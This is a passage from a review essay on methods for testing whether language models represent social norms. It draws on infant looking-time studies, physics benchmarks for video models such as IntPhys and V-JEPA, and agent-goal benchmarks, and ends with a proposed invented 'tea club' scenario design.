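Bian and Baillargeon later tested whether children also expect group loyalty to outweigh personal preference. Children as young as two did when other groups were present, according to Steimer's article for the University of Chicago.

### What people do after a wrong

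Other experiments look at what happens after someone breaks a norm. In *Toddlers and infants expect individuals to refrain from helping an ingroup victim's aggressor* (2019), Ting, He and Baillargeon showed 198 one-year-olds and two-and-a-half-year-olds a thief taking a toy from a victim while a bystander watched. The thief later needed help with a task, and the bystander either helped or got in the way.

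Children were surprised when a bystander helped a thief who had stolen from a member of the bystander's group, even if the thief belonged to that group too. They were not surprised when the victim came from another group, when nothing marked the groups, when there was no theft, or when the bystander did not know about the theft.

These results are hard to explain by a general sense of good and bad. Helping is more pleasant than hindering, so a child who simply expected pleasant events should have been surprised by the hindering. Withholding help also resembles a mild sanction, so children may have been predicting how people respond to a broken norm.

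In *Infants expect leaders to right wrongs*, Stavans and Baillargeon found that 17-month-olds expected a leader to step in when a group member took more than a fair share, but did not expect this of a puppet who was not the leader. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes another condition, in which the bear that got no toy had made clear that she did not want one. The shares were just as unequal, but infants no longer expected the leader to redistribute the toys. This control works like a hint trial because it keeps the apparent violation but shows that nobody was wronged.

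Ting and Baillargeon (2021), in *Toddlers draw broad negative inferences from wrongdoers' moral violations*, examined what toddlers expect a wrongdoer to do next. In four experiments, 152 toddlers aged 25 months saw one character harm another. If they took the harm as a violation of loyalty or of the rule against harming others, they were not surprised when the wrongdoer later divided things unfairly between two new characters, but they were surprised when the wrongdoer generously gave another character most of a resource the two were supposed to share. If they did not take the harm as a violation, they were surprised by the unfair division but not by the generosity.

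Fair division is obligatory, while giving away most of one's share is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. Toddlers had lower expectations of both from someone who had done wrong. They may have seen the wrongdoer as a bad person, which is closer to a general evaluation than to knowledge of particular norms. The comparison with harm that broke no norm is therefore essential, because it shows that an unpleasant act alone did not change what toddlers expected.

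*Do Infants Attribute Moral Traits?* found that 14-month-olds looked longer at an unfair division than a fair one when the distributor had earlier helped someone, but equally at both when the distributor had hindered someone. Infants seem to have stopped expecting fairness from the hinderer without coming to expect unfairness.

Infants may not be judging character in every study of this kind. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out that infants who see one individual help another may be learning about their relationship. For example, infants in an earlier study noticed when an actor switched from helping to hindering, but the recipient was always the same, so the change could have been in the actor's character or in the actor's feelings toward that recipient. Experiments that introduce new recipients for the test, as Ting and Baillargeon's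 did, are less open to the relationship explanation.

### Expected or obligatory?

An infant who looks longer at an unfair division may expect people to share equally without thinking that they should. Surian and colleagues ask whether infants also have a sense of obligation.

Some experiments test infants' expectations about praise, blame, reward and punishment. Ten-month-olds were surprised when a third party rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if the third party had seen the distribution. Nine-month-olds were surprised when a third party hit a fair distributor, rather than an unfair one, with a stick. A comparable test for a language model is whether it expects the police to fine a speeding driver.

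Surian and colleagues say that such findings link fairness to obligation "only weakly", because people also punish out of dislike or to control someone's behaviour. They call the overall evidence consistent with an early sense of obligation but not conclusive. Some psychologists accept only explicit judgments, justifications and protests that use words such as "should" as evidence. Infants cannot meet that standard, but a language model easily can by repeating what people have written.

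Surian and colleagues suggest comparing infants' reactions to obligatory and supererogatory acts, as Ting and Baillargeon began to do. The corresponding test for a model would contrast failing to do something required with failing to do something merely admirable. Either omission can be common and can disappoint people, but only the first should lead the model to expect blame.

*Human infants are aroused and concerned by moral transgressions* (Kassecker, Verschoor and Schmidt, 2023) uses a different measure, pupil dilation. At 18 months, infants' pupils widened more at a moral violation, in which someone came to harm, than at a violation of a harmless convention, and the infants also showed more signs of concern. The infants could tell which kind of violation it was only from earlier conversation between the people in the scene. The conversation therefore served as a modulation trial in words,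 which is the form such a trial must take for a language model. However, wider pupils indicate arousal, and infants could be aroused by harm without thinking that anyone had broken a rule.

Not all toddlers outside Europe and North America look longer at unequal divisions. Surian and colleagues found only one published study of fairness in toddlers from small-scale societies. In it, Meristo and Zeidler compared children aged 12 to 20 months from Sweden and from two Kenyan peoples, the Kikuyu and the Samburu. Swedish children looked longer at unequal divisions, Kikuyu children looked equally long at both, and Samburu children looked longer at equal divisions. The difference suggests that early experience shapes these expectations, but we cannot tell from it whether children learned what people around them usually do or what those people think one should do.

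### Does longer looking mean surprise?

All but one of these conclusions depend on looking behaviour, and some psychologists doubt that it can support them. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that researchers should give up the method altogether.

Paulus identifies two weak steps in inferring what infants know from how long they look. The first is the step from longer looking to surprise, since people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and can be surprised without staring. The second is the step from surprise to a specific piece of knowledge. Even if a scene with two puppets and a toy surprises an infant, the researcher has to assume that the infant noticed the intended feature among many and understood it as intended. Paulus cites a study in which adults watched three scenarios from infant research on false beliefs and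 found only one of them plausible.

Paulus also worries that no result could count against the method. Older children sometimes fail tests of knowledge that infants seem to have, judging by their looking times. Defenders could explain away any such failure by saying that the other tests are too demanding.

A related criticism is that simpler perceptual processes could explain the results. Haith (1998) argued that researchers should exclude every such explanation before crediting infants with concepts. Schöner and Thelen (2006) built a mathematical model of how infants' interest in a display rises and fades. Although the model contained no knowledge of objects, it reproduced the looking times from the rotating-screen experiments, including effects of the order of events that had puzzled researchers.

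Bogartz and colleagues tested the perceptual explanation with a factorial design. In the original experiment, every infant first watched the same event, so the impossible test event always had the same relation to the familiar one. In their version, 36 infants aged five and a half months first watched one of three events repeatedly: the screen rotated 180 degrees with no box, stopped at a box after 120 degrees, or rotated 180 degrees apparently through the box. Every infant then saw all three events and a 120-degree rotation with no box.

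Bogartz and colleagues found that how long infants looked at an event depended on which event they had seen first, as expected if novelty and familiarity attract them. If impossibility attracted them, they should have looked longest at the screen passing through the box, whichever event they were used to. In a further experiment, infants who had seen an event only a few times were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation than infants who had seen it more often.

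Margoni and colleagues argue that such explanations fail as a general account. Later experiments dropped the long habituation phase, so boredom with a repeated event can't explain why infants looked longer at a new one. Others made the familiar event the surprising one. In one, 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the barrier was removed, they looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it took a new, direct path. The jump was more familiar, but it no longer made sense. Infants did not show this preference if the barrier had never been in the way.

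Stahl and Kibbe reply to Paulus in *Great expectations* (2022) that critics invent a separate perceptual explanation for each experiment and miss the pattern across hundreds of them. Some experiments also have controls whose results are very hard to explain perceptually. In one, six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face turned out to have changed into a ball, but not when the face was upside down, although the visual difference was about the same size.

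Their best evidence comes from what infants do next. After seeing a toy car appear to roll through a wall, infants were more likely to bang the car against something, and after seeing an object appear to float, they were more likely to drop it. They also learned new facts about the surprising objects more readily. When an experimenter revealed a hole in the wall, infants no longer preferred the car. Fear or idle interest could explain longer looking, but it is hard to see why either would lead infants to test the exact property that had seemed wrong.

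This defence is stronger for physics than for norms. The fairness experiments found no behaviour as specific as infants banging the car that went through the wall, and Stahl and Kibbe acknowledge that studies of infants' prosocial expectations have given mixed results. The direction of an effect can also be uncertain. In *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, infants looked for 11.85 seconds when an attacker hit an unfair character and 6.39 seconds when the attacker hit a fair one. If they had expected the unfair character to be hit, they should have looked longer when the fair one was hit, as the nine-month-olds in the stick experiment did. Infants clearly distinguished the two events in both studies, but the method would prove very little if longer looking at either event counted as understanding.

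A failure to find an effect can be informative if researchers show that infants followed the scene. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* found no evidence that 12-month-olds have a general concept of helping as making another individual better off. Confusing animations are unlikely to explain this, because a control with 24 infants of the same age and almost the same displays gave strong evidence that they understood what the character in need of help was trying to reach. A test of language models needs a similar check that the model has kept track of who did what to whom.

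The dispute only partly applies to language models. Researchers calculate surprisal directly from a model's probabilities, so they don't have to interpret an ambiguous stare. But they may still be wrong about which feature of a story the model responds to, just as they may be wrong about which feature of a puppet show an infant responds to. The lesson from Bogartz and colleagues also applies. If every story has the same opening, a model's response to the violation may depend on how much the ending resembles that opening, so researchers need to vary the openings independently of the norm.

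### A large replication with a different measure

Most infant experiments are small, so large replications are valuable. The best known for social evaluation is ManyBabies 4, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025). It repeated a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, and then chose between the two characters. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months.

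Of the infants tested, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a control in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The preference for helpers is therefore absent, or it is weaker or slower to develop than earlier studies suggested.

The replication measured which character infants reached for, not how long they looked when an expectation was violated. An infant could expect people to help each other without preferring a particular helper, so the result does not refute the experiments on fairness and loyalty, but it does weaken an argument for them. Surian and colleagues support the looking-time results by citing evidence that infants choose fair characters over unfair ones, and ManyBabies 4 shows that an established finding about such choices can disappear in a larger sample. The experiments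 with giraffes and stickers used groups much like those in the earlier studies of helping, and nobody has repeated them on a comparable scale.

### Surprise in the adult brain

Brain recordings might show whether surprise at a broken norm differs from surprise at a floating box, which looking times cannot. Adults are easier to scan than infants. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults while they watched videos made for infant experiments. Some videos showed physical violations, such as one solid object passing through another. Others showed people or characters behaving irrationally, such as taking a long route when a short one was available.

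Early visual areas of the brain did not distinguish expected events from unexpected ones, which counts against a purely visual explanation. A network involved in directing attention responded more strongly to unexpected events of both kinds. The left supramarginal gyrus responded preferentially to the physical violations. Adults thus have a general response to unexpected events and at least one response that depends on the kind of event.

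A language model's strong overall response to norm violations could likewise be a general reaction to anything unexpected. To find a response specific to norms, researchers would have to include physical violations and other oddities that are equally surprising. The videos of irrational behaviour can't stand in for norm violations, because taking a needlessly long route breaks no social norm.

In an older study, *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum and colleagues (2009) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of strict Christians and non-Christians as they read survey statements on moral issues such as euthanasia. A single word, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", determined whether a statement clashed with the reader's values. Readers' brains began responding to a clash within about a quarter of a second of that word. The word's frequency and length could not explain the result, because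 a word that clashed with one group's values could fit the other's.

Strong disagreement also affected a brain response that usually reflects how well a word's meaning fits its context. Responses to moral and semantic violations may therefore overlap even in people, who certainly represent norms, so a similar overlap in a language model would not show that the model fails to distinguish broken norms from odd phrases. But the readers were reacting to opinions they rejected, and people can object to an opinion without being surprised that someone else holds it.

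## What physics tests of video models teach about measuring surprise

Researchers who test video models don't need to measure looking times, because they can calculate how far a model's prediction was from what happened next. They still have to work out what caused the error, and researchers testing for norms can learn several things from their attempts since 2018.

### From looking time to prediction error

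A video model is a program that predicts video. The researcher gives it the first frames of a clip, called the context, and compares its prediction for the rest with the frames that follow. The difference is the prediction error, which takes the place of looking time. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops, a model that has learned that hidden objects persist should make a large error.

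Some models predict pixels. A drawback, according to Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) in *IntPhys 2019*, is that such a model could predict every object's position correctly and still get the color or texture wrong. Other models turn each stretch of video into vectors, comparable to a language model's hidden states, and predict the vectors of later frames.

Prediction error also depends on things that have nothing to do with physics, such as how busy the scene is. Researchers therefore compare matched clips, as they do with infants. Xu and Cai, in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair as

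S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

where E is the average prediction error over a clip. A positive S counts as a correct answer, so a model that guesses will get about half the pairs right.

### Why the clips come in fours

A pair of clips can still mislead. Riochet and colleagues built IntPhys, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) that includes scenes in which a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops. The number of objects stays the same in possible clips, while in impossible clips one object becomes two or two become one. Combining each starting number with each ending number gives a set of four clips.

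Suppose that a model knows nothing about hidden objects but finds two objects harder to predict than one. A second model has the same difficulty but also registers when the number changes. With invented figures, their errors might be:

| Objects before and after | Status | Error of the first model | Error of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, then one | Possible | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two, then two | Possible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
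| One, then two | Impossible | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two, then one | Impossible | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the researcher used only the two clips that begin with one object, the first model would score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and appear to understand that objects persist. Over all four clips, its error averages 0.4 on both the possible and the impossible clips, so S is zero. The second model's error averages 0.4 on the possible clips and 0.5 on the impossible ones, so S is 0.1. The set of four works because the possible and impossible clips contain the same frames, pixel for pixel, in different combinations.

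Riochet and colleagues also use a harder measure, based on whether the model gives possible clips higher plausibility scores than impossible ones across the whole test, without matching them. A model can pass the matched test and fail this one if differences between scenes affect its scores much more than the violation does.

### What each benchmark added

IntPhys tests whether models expect objects to keep existing, keep their shape, and move along continuous paths. Its training clips show only possible events, so a model cannot learn to recognize impossible ones from labeled examples. Half of the impossible events happen in plain sight and half behind a screen. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that the original baseline's error rate for object permanence was as low as 0.33 when the violation was visible but 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, when it was hidden. *Occlusion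 resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) describes a model that did clearly better on hidden events, though it still struggled with hidden breaks in an object's path.

Other groups used different kinds of models and evidence. A 2019 study compared people's judgments with the surprise of ADEPT, a model that combined rough representations of objects with probabilistic reasoning about physics. PLATO (2022) learned to represent objects from visual experience and came with a new set of test videos, Physical Concepts.

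InfLevel (2022), co-authored by Renée Baillargeon, uses filmed scenes instead of simulations, and the clips in each pair differ visibly only in lighting. For two of its three principles, gravity and solidity, the model must first watch a separate event that shows the objects involved. GRASP (2024) covers ten principles in about 4,000 simulated videos, but it was designed for judging videos one at a time, and its pairs are less carefully matched.

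*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) again uses sets of four videos, but with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick obstacle on it, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is correct when the path is clear and impossible when it is blocked. Similarly, an insult can be acceptable at a comedy roast but not at a dinner.

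### V-JEPA's success and its limits

The best-known positive result comes from *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting vectors for hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA was not trained to judge whether events are possible, but it picked out the impossible clip in 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs, 66 per cent of GRASP pairs and 62 per cent of InfLevel pairs.

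Garrido and colleagues ran the same tests on untrained networks with random settings. Such a network can succeed only by chance or because of a flaw in the videos. On IntPhys, the untrained networks got about 51 per cent right, roughly what chance would produce. On GRASP's videos about support, they averaged 58 per cent, which suggests that the clips differ in some way that reveals the answer. A smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 98 per cent on those videos, so the flaw cannot explain its success there. But on GRASP's tests of solidity, collision and color constancy, that version did not do reliably better than the untrained networks.

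It also failed to beat them on gravity and solidity in InfLevel, but this failure is weak evidence about its grasp of physics. The model could process only three or four seconds of video at a time, so its input left out the earlier event it needed to make the judgment. Researchers who study infants face the same ambiguity when a baby has not registered the relevant property.

How the researcher combines the errors also matters. Garrido and colleagues got better results from the average error over a clip when comparing matched pairs, and from the largest error at any moment when judging clips one at a time. The largest error depends less on how complicated the rest of the scene is, but an ordinary event, such as an object entering the frame, also produces a spike. On IntPhys, they reduced such spikes by repeating each prediction with contexts of different lengths and keeping the smallest error.

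For the other two benchmarks, the researchers chose whichever context length worked best for each principle. They defend this as a way to find out whether the model has the necessary information, and report that using one fixed length made little difference for V-JEPA. Still, picking the scoring method after seeing the results can make a weak effect look stronger. In a test of norms, it is safer to choose the method using one set of stories and report the results on another.

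The comparison with language models that accept video is less informative. These models produce only text, so Garrido and colleagues asked them which of two clips was impossible. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in about 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. Alibaba's open model Qwen2-VL often gave each answer a probability close to one half. Both results come from asking the models a question, so they do not measure surprise at the video itself. Asking a model and measuring its predictions can give different results, as Song and colleagues found for grammar.

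### The fall on IntPhys 2

On the harder benchmark, V-JEPA's advantage almost disappeared. The table gives accuracy in per cent, as Bordes and colleagues report it.

| Model | How the researchers tested it | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Error in predicting vectors | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Error in predicting vectors | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | Error in predicting video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
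| VideoMAEv2 | Error in predicting pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Asking whether the event is plausible | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | Rating plausibility, majority of three | Not given | 96.4 |

The IntPhys 2 figures overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and report the best run. The figures are also from 2025. Google has since released much stronger models, so the figures don't show what today's language models can do with video.

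The fall from 98 to 54 per cent shows that a model can pass a well-controlled test and fail a version with richer scenes. A language model that passes a test of norms with two-sentence stories could also fail with stories a page long. V-JEPA's earlier success may still have been real, because IntPhys 2 requires a model to remember hidden objects for longer, and Bordes and colleagues think that memory is a notable part of the problem.

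Part of the benchmark consists of scenes rendered three times with differences that people easily miss, such as moving clouds. A language model was counted as correct only if it gave the right answer for all three versions, and these small differences could change its answers. The wording of the question also had a large effect, and the best wording for one model was not always the best for another. For stories, the equivalent check is to paraphrase each one several times and see whether the result stays the same.

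The models may have scored low because they learned from the wrong kind of video. Online videos are edited for viewers, whereas infants see the world from their own position. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models scored 52 to 54 per cent, including V-JEPA 2, which had learned from far more video. This does not rule out that infants learn physics from experience, because the children wore the cameras for only about two hours a week and video does not record what they felt or tried to do.

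Su and colleagues also plotted the models' errors frame by frame for two pairs of clips, one that all the V-JEPA models got right and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the errors for the possible and impossible clips rose and fell almost together. Each result depended on a small difference between two averages over many frames, and a little noise could have reversed it. The percentage of correct pairs alone doesn't show this, because a pair with a tiny difference counts as much as a pair with a large one.

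A more encouraging result comes from a small model for controlling simulated robots and other moving agents. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's prediction error on three versions of the same scene: one where nothing odd happened, one where an object suddenly changed color, and one where one or more objects jumped to a random place. The jump raised the error in all three environments tested (p < 0.01), while the color change had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

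The color change is a control for visual novelty, and the result suggests that the model does not respond equally to every abrupt change. But objects do not normally change color by themselves either, and other benchmarks treat such a change as a violation of physics. The model may represent position in more detail than color, in which case it responded weakly because it failed to detect the change. A test of norms can use an odd but permitted act as a control only if the model has been shown to detect it.

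### Surprise in the wrong place

None of these scores, whether they use the average or the largest error, show where in the picture the error occurred. If a ball vanishes on the left while the model makes a larger error about a shadow on the right, the clip may get the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai tested how often this happens.

For each pair of clips, they marked the first frame in which the relevant object looked different between the two clips, and the area of the picture where it differed. They calculated a global score from the error across the whole picture and a local score from the error in the marked area alone. For some tests, they also calculated an intermediate score from the error across the whole picture, but only during the violation.

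Their most detailed comparison used 150 pairs from Physical Concepts and an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA model they were training on BabyView, a collection of head-camera videos from young children.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Global score wrong | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The local and global scores led to different verdicts on 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent. In one pair, the local score was correctly positive at 0.0691, but the global score was −0.0169 because errors elsewhere in the picture outweighed the response to the violation. In another, the global score was barely positive at 0.000739, while the local score was −0.0318. A researcher who saw only the global score would count the second pair as a success, although the model's error at the violation was larger for the possible clip.

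Of the 66 pairs that the global score got right, 19 were judged correctly because of some other part of the picture. This is a strong argument against relying on the global score. But the model showed little or no competence. It got 44 per cent of pairs right by the global score and 47 per cent by the local one, when guessing would give 50, so many of the disagreements may be noise. The 28.7 per cent does not show how often a capable model would succeed for the wrong reason.

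Localized scoring did not consistently raise accuracy either. On tests of continuity, the accuracy of the model from Su and colleagues fell from about 80 per cent to 54 when Xu and Cai scored only the marked area, which suggests that much of its apparent success came from outside that area. The original V-JEPA's accuracy rose from about 68 per cent to 73. On tests of whether objects keep their direction of motion, all four models stayed below 50 per cent with both scoring methods.

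Agreement between the two scores does not show that a model understands physics, because they agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. The BabyView model's scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs before any training, 59 per cent partway through and 89 per cent at the end, when its accuracy on Physical Concepts was still close to chance. Xu and Cai also found that the local score grew during training, but they calculated this only from pairs that both scores got right, so the growth means that the model responded more strongly on those pairs, not that it got more pairs right.

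The local score can also be misleading. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models made a larger error in the marked area for the possible clip than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai tentatively suggest that this happened because an object was moving there only in the possible clip, and movement is harder to predict than an empty background. Scoring the marked area therefore helps only if what appears there is equally predictable in both clips apart from the violation.

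Text has an advantage here because a researcher can keep the critical words identical, change the earlier sentences that determine whether they describe a violation, and score surprise at those words alone. For example, the researcher can compare surprise at "insulted" after a description of a dinner party and after a description of a comedy roast, with the word in the same position in both texts.

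### Tests about goals and efficient action

Of the benchmarks that adapt the infant method to machines, the two that come closest to norms are about what agents want and how they pursue it. One of them, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), contains 8,400 short animations in which a simple shape moves towards objects, sometimes over walls, ramps or gaps. A model is first shown how the shape behaves and then how it acts in a new situation. In one scenario, the shape jumps over a wall to reach its goal. The wall then disappears, and the shape either goes straight to the goal, as expected, or makes the same jump even though nothing is in the way.

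A model could pass this test with the crude rule that shapes jump only when there is a wall. To rule this out, some versions keep the wall but place it out of the shape's way or add a door. In another version, the surprising event is the shape moving straight through the wall, so a model that merely favors the shortest path would fail.

To check the animations, Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate how surprising the test videos were. The average rating was higher for the surprising video in every pair, and an individual person's ratings put the pair in the right order about 91 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested two models, giving both the positions of the objects so that errors in visual perception could not explain a failure. BIPaCK has a built-in physics simulator and infers which goals and levels of effort would explain the shape's movements. ToMnet-G is a neural network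 that learns to predict movements from examples.

After training on every type of trial, BIPaCK scored 96 per cent and the network 90, about the same as a person. When Shu and colleagues left one type of trial out of the training and tested the models on it, BIPaCK still scored 94 per cent, but the network fell to 65. On the trials in which the shape moves through a wall, the network scored 5 per cent, because its surprise score was almost always lower for the impossible path than for the sensible one.

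The network scored 90 per cent overall, but breaking down its results on the shape's preferences shows that it relied on a shortcut. It had learned that shapes avoid difficult obstacles, which was usually enough to get the right answer. When the object that the shape liked less was also harder to reach, the network got every trial right. When both objects were equally hard to reach, so that only the shape's earlier choices showed which one it preferred, the network scored 57 and 67 per cent on the two types of trial.

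*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses videos of flat shapes moving around a grid. Each test begins with eight videos that establish a pattern. The unexpected outcome then usually looks more like those videos than the expected one does, so a model that responds to visual novelty will rate the expected outcome as more surprising. For example, a shape repeatedly goes to the same object on the same side, and then the two objects swap places. If the shape prefers that object, it should take a new path to reach it. The unexpected outcome is that it follows the familiar path, which now leads to the other object.

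The benchmark also includes cases in which an observer should have no strong expectation. If one shape has always preferred an object, the observer still can't infer what a newcomer will prefer. Similar cases would be useful in tests of norms, because knowing a norm includes knowing whom it does not bind. A test with only violations and matched permitted acts would not detect a model that applies every norm to everyone.

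In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues later gave six of these tasks to both 11-month-old infants and three neural networks. The infants were tested over video calls, in 288 sessions. Such direct comparisons are rare. The infants did not always respond as the benchmark's designers had expected.

Infants looked longer when a shape went to a new object instead of its usual one (p = 0.049), and when a shape that had always moved efficiently took a needless detour (p = 0.008). They looked about as long at a shape going to the other object when its usual one was walled in as when both were within reach. They also showed no overall surprise when a shape fetched a key it no longer needed. If anything, they looked longer when a newcomer chose a different object than when the familiar shape did (p = 0.071), perhaps because the newcomer was novel.

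A benchmark inspired by infant research may therefore not reflect what infants do, and a model isn't necessarily wrong if it differs from infants on a task they may not have understood. The two tasks with a clear infant result allow a fair comparison, and the networks matched the infants on only one of them.

Like the infants, the networks were more surprised when a shape that had moved efficiently began to take detours. But in the other task, they were more surprised when the shape went to its usual object in a new place than when it went to a new object in the usual place. They had apparently learned where the shape usually went rather than which object was its goal.

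Another task casts doubt on the networks' success with efficiency. In this task, the shape had been taking unnecessary detours. The networks' surprise was high when it then took the direct path, because they had predicted more detours. Infants tended to look longer when the shape took another detour, as if they expected efficiency by default, but this tendency was not statistically reliable (p = 0.119). A model that only predicts that past behavior will continue will seem to understand efficiency whenever it watches an efficient agent. It would also seem to understand norms if every character in its stories had always behaved well.

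The networks in both studies were small, and the researchers trained them on the benchmark's own videos, so we cannot infer from the results how a large language model would do. Models that reason explicitly about goals, such as BIPaCK, have an advantage on such tasks, and *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) takes the same approach to the grid world. These models succeed partly because their makers built in the assumption that agents weigh rewards against effort. Nobody can build in a comparable assumption for norms, which often require people to do what is burdensome or inefficient, such as waiting in a queue when they could walk to the front.

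### From impossible events to forbidden ones

The set of four clips can be matched by a set of four stories. Each story opens at a formal dinner or a comedy roast, and then a guest either thanks or insults the host. If a model assigns a low probability to insults in general, its surprise rises in both settings, and this effect cancels out when the two settings are compared. The cancellation is less complete than in the videos because the word "roast" is itself associated with insults.

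A bigger difference is that a model should always have a higher prediction error for the violation in a physics test, but not always in a test of norms. Riochet and colleagues reason that impossible events have zero probability in the real world, so a model that has seen only possible events should always predict them less accurately. Norm violations such as mild speeding happen all the time, so a model that has learned how common they are should not be surprised by them.

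The answer key for norms has to come from people, as it partly did for *AGENT*. Almost anyone can say whether a ball should pass through a brick, but whether a guest should finish everything on the plate depends on where the dinner takes place, so the raters need to belong to the group in the story. They should judge separately how likely the act is and whether it is allowed, since a single rating of surprise would mix the two.

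Riochet and colleagues compare their method to earlier tests that give language models sentences with grammatical errors and check whether the models detect the errors. Grammar is closer to norms than physics is because, like etiquette, it differs between communities, and its rules remain rules even though people break them every day.

Because norms vary, a model also has to work out which ones are in force. The usual physics tests do not require this, since the same laws hold in every clip. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, came closer to testing this in more than 13 language models that accept images or video. They showed the models example videos from worlds with altered physics and asked what would happen in a new collision. In one such world, only red objects could pass through others, much as some norms apply only to some members of a group.

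The models did poorly. The examples improved their answers only when the physics in them agreed with what the models had already learned. If the same were true of norms, a model would do well with familiar etiquette and fail with an unfamiliar norm, such as a rule that guests must insult the cooking. But the models also tended to ignore the videos and rely on the text, so they may have missed the altered law rather than failed to apply it. A story avoids this problem because it can state the unfamiliar norm in words.

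## Writing scenarios that surface cues cannot solve

When a story states a norm in words, a model can sometimes predict the outcome from the wording alone. If a story says that guests must never insult the host and then has a guest insult him, a model could predict an angry reaction from "must", "never" and "insult" without registering that anyone broke a rule. The writer has to make such clues point equally to both outcomes. The steps are to choose a norm, write the context and the act, decide which words to measure, add controls and have people check the items.

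### Choosing a norm and fixing the act

A famous norm is a poor choice because the training text probably contains the rule, along with stories about people who broke it and what happened to them. An invented norm avoids this and lets the writer decide how common the act is, as with glubbing. But the test then covers only a norm stated in the prompt, as with the village where compliments are unlucky.

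The act should then stay the same while the context changes, as with the insult at the dinner and the roast. Psychologists already write such items for people. *Influence of Positive and Threatened Awe on the Attitude Toward Norm Violations* describes a set in which Jacob is cycling in a bike lane, on a city sidewalk or on a highway, and volunteers rate how inappropriate this is. A model could rank these three scenes correctly without representing a norm, because "cycling" often appears near "bike lane" in text, and cycling on a highway is rare and dangerous as well as improper.

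In *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed the same sentence, "So she sped up the car immediately," after three different contexts. Readers first learned that children were crossing the road in front of the driver, that her car had no gas, or that she was late for work. Depending on the context, the sentence described something immoral, nonsensical or ordinary.

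The researchers also calculated GPT-3's surprisal at the critical words in 90 such sets. It averaged 6.32 bits in the ordinary context, 8.14 in the immoral one and 12.04 in the nonsensical one. The 1.82-bit gap between the ordinary and immoral contexts corresponds to a probability about 3.5 times lower in the immoral one. Because the words were identical, their frequency and length cannot explain the gap. But volunteers had rated the immoral versions as less plausible than the ordinary ones (2.73 against 4.70 on a five-point scale) and more emotional. The higher surprisal may reflect only how rarely drivers speed up towards children. Meng and colleagues warn that the contexts may have differed in emotion, predictability and how strongly they primed the critical words.

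To separate a norm from rarity, the writer has to vary the two independently, which is easier with an invented group.

### An example: the tea club

The following item family is an invented illustration, not material from a published experiment. Every story has the same frame:

> A tea club meets on Thursdays. The members drink from one bowl, which they pass around the table. *[The rule and the habit go here.]* Mira is a member, and the rules apply only to members. Mira took a sip and passed the bowl to the right. The others *thanked / scolded* her.

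Four contexts combine a rule with a habit.

| Context | Rule and habit | "Scolded", if the model represents the rule | "Scolded", if it tracks only habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required, common | At this club, passing the bowl to the left is required and staying to wash up is optional. In practice, most members pass it to the left and few stay to wash up. | Likely | Likely |
| Required, rare | At this club, passing the bowl to the left is required and staying to wash up is optional. In practice, few members pass it to the left and most stay to wash up. | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
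| Optional, common | At this club, passing the bowl to the left is optional and staying to wash up is required. In practice, most members pass it to the left and few stay to wash up. | Unlikely | Likely |
| Optional, rare | At this club, passing the bowl to the left is optional and staying to wash up is required. In practice, few members pass it to the left and most stay to wash up. | Unlikely | Unlikely |

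The washing-up rule is included so that all four contexts contain exactly the same words, and only their arrangement determines whether Mira has broken a rule. Nobody washes up until the end of the evening, so she has neither kept nor broken the washing-up rule when the others react.

The two middle rows matter most because the explanations make different predictions there, as they did for speeding and top hats. The prediction for "required, rare" is weaker because people may not bother to enforce a rule that few follow. On Bicchieri's account, such a rule might not even be a social norm.

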